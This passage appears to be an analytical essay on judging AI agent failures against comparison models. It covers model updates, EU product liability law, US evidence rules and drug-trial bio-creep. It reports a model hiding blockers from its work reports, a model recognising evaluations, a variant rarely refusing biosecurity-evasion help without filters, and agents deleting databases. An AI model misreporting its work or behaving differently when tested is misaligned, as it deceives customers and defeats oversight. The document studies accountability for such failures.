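The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

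GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore safer than the previous version in some ways and less safe in others. The previous version is probably a poor comparison model for showing that a failure was avoidable if the agent exceeded its authority, but it is a good one if the agent reported a job as finished without mentioning that it never found the customer's file. Omissions can also keep a customer who relies on the agent's reports from noticing other failures until much later.

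The size of the increase is unclear. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't specify what the model is being compared with. Even if we knew, we couldn't tell from the ratio alone how many omissions would be prevented by going back to the old version.

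OpenAI also added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. For a failure in Codex, the new model with these instructions is a better comparison than the old version, because it keeps the new model's improvements. A business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have to write similar instructions itself. If it didn't, and the agent hid a failure, the business and OpenAI could each argue that the other might have prevented it.

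Tests may also make a newer model look better than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores from one version to the next mean that developers are losing ground. His worry is reasonable for the fall in improper actions, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, but it gives less reason to doubt the rise in omissions, which appeared despite any such effect.

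Filters can hide a regression too. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, asked an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading biosecurity screening. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variant rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off, whereas earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

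Every variant with full safeguards had refused throughout, so comparing the finished products would have shown no regression. But the early variant would have depended much more on its filters than its predecessor did. An investigator comparing two versions should run both versions with and without their filters where the developer allows it, particularly if the failure began with a request that got past a filter.

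## What happens to the comparison when models keep changing

An investigator can compare two systems only if both stay the same for long enough to test. Courts developed the reasonable alternative design test for products that don't change after they are made. Every ladder from one production run has the same design, so an engineer can compare one with a safer ladder years later. But a hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can change it between one request and the next.

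### One name, many systems

A hosted model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), instructions, filters and tools can all change separately. Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's answers for four days in April 2026. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 and began restoring the older version of the model the next day. After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, Railway changed what a deletion command does, though it had neither trained nor sold the agent.

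Suppose the developer of the invented agent replaces the weights twice, edits the system prompt six times, adjusts a filter three times and alters a tool once over six months, making each change on a different day. Its customers will have used 13 different systems under one name.

Version names only partly identify the system that was running when a failure happened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of models and their identifiers. Some identifiers include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and others, such as gpt-5.5, do not. One DeepSeek model is listed as deepseek-reasoner, with no version. Even with a dated name, an investigator doesn't know which prompt, filters and tools a particular product used at the time.

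An unannounced change to an agent can make a replay misleading. Suppose the invented agent deletes the database in August, when its failure rate is 30%, and the developer adds a warning to the prompt in September without telling anyone. Investigators who request the agent by name in October would get the changed version and might measure a failure rate of 12%. The best rival's rate is 5%, so the gap would appear to be seven percentage points instead of 25. If the rival's rate must be at least ten points lower for the deletion to count as avoidable, the investigators would wrongly conclude that it was not.

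### Four dates for one comparison

The choice of comparison model also depends on the date used, which could be the date of the deployed model's release, the incident, the investigation or the court's judgment. Suppose investigators have a faithful copy of the deployed model, and it deletes the database in 30 of 100 replays. They compare it with the best rival on sale at each of those dates.

| Date of comparison | Best rival's deletions in 100 replays | Reduction from 30 |
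|---|---|---|
| Release, in February | 24 | 6 |
| Deletion, in August | 5 | 25 |
| Investigation, in November | 3 | 27 |
| Judgment, two years later | 0 | 30 |

With a ten-point margin, the deletion was not avoidable by the standard of February but was avoidable by every later one.

Using the release date makes sense for a product that the maker can't change after selling it, and most American courts use the date of sale. For a hosted model, that date leaves out six months in which the developer could have monitored and improved its agent. A developer that learned of a dangerous behavior in March and did nothing would look no worse than one that had no warning.

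Comparing the model with those available on the date of the incident takes those months into account. It also reflects the customer's options, since they could have switched products at any time before August. But it is too strict if a better rival came out that morning. Customers need time to test a new product, and developers need time to build and check an update. A fairer rule might consider only models that had been on sale for, say, two months before the failure.

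Investigators may find it most convenient to compare against models on sale at the time of the investigation, because they can run them. The result would help a customer decide whether to upgrade now, but it would not show that anyone could have prevented the August deletion.

Comparing a model with those available at the date of judgment is the least fair choice for the developer. If models two years later never delete a database by mistake, every earlier accidental deletion counts as avoidable by that standard, and the comparison no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

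### How briefly any model has led

The choice of date matters more when the best model changes often. Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of capability. GPT-4 ranked first on it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If no future lead lasts longer than o1's, the top model will change at least about seven times during a two-year lawsuit.

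These changes complicate Jer Crane's answer that PocketOS already had the better model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 155.6, almost the same as the 155.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out that day. By 24 April, when the agent deleted the volume, at least five newer models had higher scores. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, at 156.3, eight days earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, at 158.6, the day before.

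Crane's claim was therefore easier to defend in February than in April, although the difference is small. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6, 152.3 to 163.1, includes the scores of all five newer models. It would also be unreasonable to expect a small company to switch to a model that was one day old.

### The EU ties the date to control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with products that change after sale. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*.

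Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not use it to recover the value of its database. A family could claim if an AI agent deleted their photographs and they had to pay €2,000 to restore them.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7(3) adds that a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better product or an update exists or comes out later. A family therefore can't win just by showing that a newer version of the agent leaves photographs alone. Because of the word "sole", a court can still consider the newer version together with other evidence, such as a warning that the developer ignored.

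The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also requires courts to consider when the product went on sale or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when it left that control. Under Article 4(5), the ability to supply updates counts as control, and the introductory recitals in the adopted text confirm this. A hosted model stays under its developer's control while the developer runs it, so a court would probably judge it by the standard at the time of the incident.

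Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes the underlying principle as liability following control. On this reading, the Directive moves the date forward, but a court still considers what the manufacturer could have foreseen at that date and whether a safety measure would have been worth its cost.

The manufacturer has two defences that depend on dates. One normally lets it escape liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety".

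Under Article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not yet allow anyone to discover the defect. The article refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a developer might argue that it only has to prove this for the launch date. Recital 52 weakens that argument because it mentions only the period of control. It also judges discoverability by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. Individual countries may remove this defence.

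Suppose a developer launches the household agent in January 2027. In April, researchers publish a test that reveals that the agent tends to delete files. In June, the developer releases a corrected version but leaves existing customers on the old one.

| When the family loses its photographs | The developer's likely position |
|---|---|
| March | It can argue that nobody could yet have discovered the defect. |
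| May | It has probably lost that argument, but can say that people were not entitled to expect a fix within a month. |
| August | It had a fix and did not install it, so the agent's apparent safety in January is little help. |

Whether this amounts to a duty to update is disputed. According to Recital 51, the Directive does not impose any obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls the inclusion of this sentence a mystery, because a manufacturer that must pay for the results of a missing update effectively has a duty to supply it. The family could use the Directive to claim compensation, but not to demand the update. Recital 51 also deals mainly with security flaws, so it is less certain how courts will treat a model that behaved badly without being attacked.

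Under Recital 40, a product counts as newly entering the market when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A model launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial modification in 2027. The modification would also restart the ten-year period for bringing claims, while smaller updates would have neither effect.

### Later fixes in American courts

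European courts may consider a manufacturer's own recall or other safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective, but the measure doesn't create a presumption that it was. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The court may admit the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

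In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown*, a 1961 case about a plane crash, an appeals court allowed evidence that the manufacturer had later changed the design of an alternator shaft, because it showed that a safer design was feasible. A defendant can usually keep such evidence out by conceding that the safer design was feasible. The developer of the invented agent might admit that it could have built a confirmation step and argue only that the interruptions would have outweighed the benefit. The jury might then not learn that the developer added the step a week after the deletion.

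The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question. The committee that drafted a 1997 amendment explained that it doesn't cover changes made after the product was manufactured but before the injury. When a model has many users, the same change can come after one user's injury and before another's. Suppose the developer adds a confirmation step for new customers on 10 June. The rule prevents a customer who lost a database on 1 June from using the change to prove a defect, but it doesn't prevent an existing customer who still has the old version and loses a database on 20 June from doing so.

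The same distinction would apply if PocketOS sued Railway. Rule 407 would prevent PocketOS from using the new delay on deletions to prove a defect, but it would not cover the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had.

Developers who announce their fixes may take an extra risk in Texas. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be admitted to prove that defect. An email telling customers about a defect could therefore be admitted as evidence even when the update it describes could not.

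### Whether using fixes as evidence discourages fixing

The federal committee gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair is not an admission of fault, since a careful company may also learn from an accident. The second, which the committee found more impressive, is that companies may put off repairs if a jury will hear about them. The committee's notes give no figures on how often this happens.

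The worry is weak when a fault keeps causing harm. Suppose each deletion leads to a $50,000 claim with a 40% chance of success, and evidence of a fix would raise that chance to 70% for claims already pending. The fix costs the developer an average of $15,000 per pending claim. If the agent would otherwise delete ten more databases a month, not fixing it costs an average of $200,000 a month. With one pending claim, the developer recovers the cost of the fix in about two days.

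With 500 pending claims, however, the fix would add $7.5 million to the developer's expected costs and take more than three years to pay for itself. A developer that planned to retire the model within a year might save money by leaving the fault in place. It would probably lose customers, and later victims could argue that it knew about the danger, but it would still have a strong incentive to delay the fix.

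Replays can avoid this problem. The plaintiff's expert can add a confirmation step to a stored copy of the deployed model and measure the result. The jury learns how well the precaution works without hearing what the developer did after the accident, so the developer gains little by delaying a fix. Outside court, an investigator can report a later fix and its date as evidence that the fix was feasible, and look for earlier evidence of what the developer knew.

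### Ten small losses

Frequent updates create another problem, because the previous version is a comparison model that moves. Suppose a developer approves each update as long as it fails no more than 10% more often than the version before it. If every update uses the full allowance, the failure rate after n updates is:

p_n = p_0 × 1.1ⁿ

Here p_0 is the first version's failure rate, which is 10% in this example.

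| Number of updates | Failure rate | Multiple of the first version's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 16.1% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 21.4% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6 |

Every update passes the test, but the tenth update fails 2.6 times as often as the original model. What a customer can prove therefore depends heavily on which version is used for comparison. By Tian and Pearl's lower limit, the ninth update would have avoided at least 9% of the tenth's failures, and the original would have avoided at least 61%. A court that asks whether the risk more than doubled would reject the comparison with the ninth update and accept the one with the original.

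Small steps are also much harder to detect. Testers would need nearly 15,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 11%, but only about 90 runs of each to have the same chance of noticing the rise from 10% to 25.9%. A developer that kept the first version and tested against it would need far fewer runs to detect the accumulated rise.

### What drug trials learned

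Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. Researchers instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. *A victim of its own progress* describes the danger of bio-creep for drugs that prevent migraine.

If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, C can pass a trial against B despite having lost much of A's benefit. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

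Basing each margin on the original evidence limits the total loss over successive replacements. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. If each new drug had to keep only half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement could have just an eighth of the original drug's effect. If each had to keep half of the effect that the original drug showed against a placebo, the third would still have at least half.

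Bio-creep may be uncommon in practice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of trials and found it rare, except when the existing drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. The figure of 2.6 is likewise an upper limit rather than a forecast, because developers usually try to make each version better. But the exception is a serious concern for hosted models, because users bring new tasks every month and the older model's prompt or filters may have changed since its last test.

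### Choosing an anchor

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that diagnoses patients. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

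In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let the software become significantly worse on both measures, but comparing each update with every version approved so far prevented this.

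A single fixed anchor has a different weakness, since software can lose all its gains and still pass. For this reason, comparing updates only with the first version gave the worst results in another simulation, where the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Similarly, if the invented agent's failure rate had fallen from 30% to 5%, an update that raised it to 28% would still beat the original. AILuminate's reference can't serve as a permanent anchor because it improves over time.

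A developer could compare each candidate with the first version, the best version so far and the current one. However, stricter rules can reject good updates. In the simulation with alternating updates, comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance, because its statistical test was less demanding and it approved good updates more readily.

### Running both versions at the same time

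An anchor's old test score can mislead even if the anchor has not changed. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it. Suppose the first version of an agent failed in 10% of jobs at launch, and the current version fails in 14% of today's jobs. The current version looks worse, but it is safer if today's jobs are harder and the first version would fail in 18% of them. Testers can find this out only by running both versions on the same jobs.

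Anyone comparing models also needs to be sure which version they are running. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Patients who switch make the two groups look more alike. A hosting company that sent some requests for the old model to the new one would likewise make the two models look more alike.

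Investigators of an incident should restore the situation from the day of the failure and run both systems in it, whereas a developer deciding on the next update should use current work. Some statistical methods for controlling errors over a long series of updates work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020).

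### Keeping old versions

All these tests require snapshots, which are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping it would cost less than $500 a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month. Running it is more expensive because it needs many chips. Newer chips and software may also cause it to produce slightly different text.

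To reproduce the deployed model, investigators need its weights as well as the system prompt, filters, tool definitions and sampling settings from the same day. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a later replay possible, but the commitment doesn't cover keeping the other components or letting a customer's expert run the reproduced model.

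The EU's Directive gives developers only a partial reason to keep snapshots. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and must presume the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. A developer that deleted the old version before anyone complained has nothing to disclose. The family might still benefit from another presumption, which applies if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely. People can generally bring claims for ten years after a product enters the market, so a developer has reason to keep snapshots for at least that long for its own defense.

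### Agreeing on the test in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. As Feng and colleagues explain, the agency proposed in 2019 that manufacturers of medical software that learns from data should file two documents. One would list the changes they expected to make, and the other would describe how they would check that each change was safe. After approval, a manufacturer could make those changes without a new review for each one. Congress put a version of this into law in 2022 as "predetermined change control plans."

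A similar plan for the invented agent might require the developer to run each candidate on 1,000 maintenance jobs alongside the first, best and current versions. It would also set the number of extra deletions that would block a release, and a deadline for restoring the old version if failures rose afterwards. After an incident, investigators could use the comparison model the developer had already named instead of choosing one with the outcome in mind. Skipping the test would be evidence of carelessness that did not depend on hindsight.

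Such a plan needs good tests, but Feng and colleagues note that the 2019 proposal did not specify any, and that a manufacturer has an incentive to list as many future changes as the FDA will allow. A developer that reuses the same 1,000 jobs may produce a model that does well on those jobs and badly on others, so it needs fresh cases for each update. Medical software usually has one stated purpose, such as finding blocked blood vessels in brain scans, but a general-purpose agent may both maintain databases and book flights, so its developer would have to decide which jobs to test.
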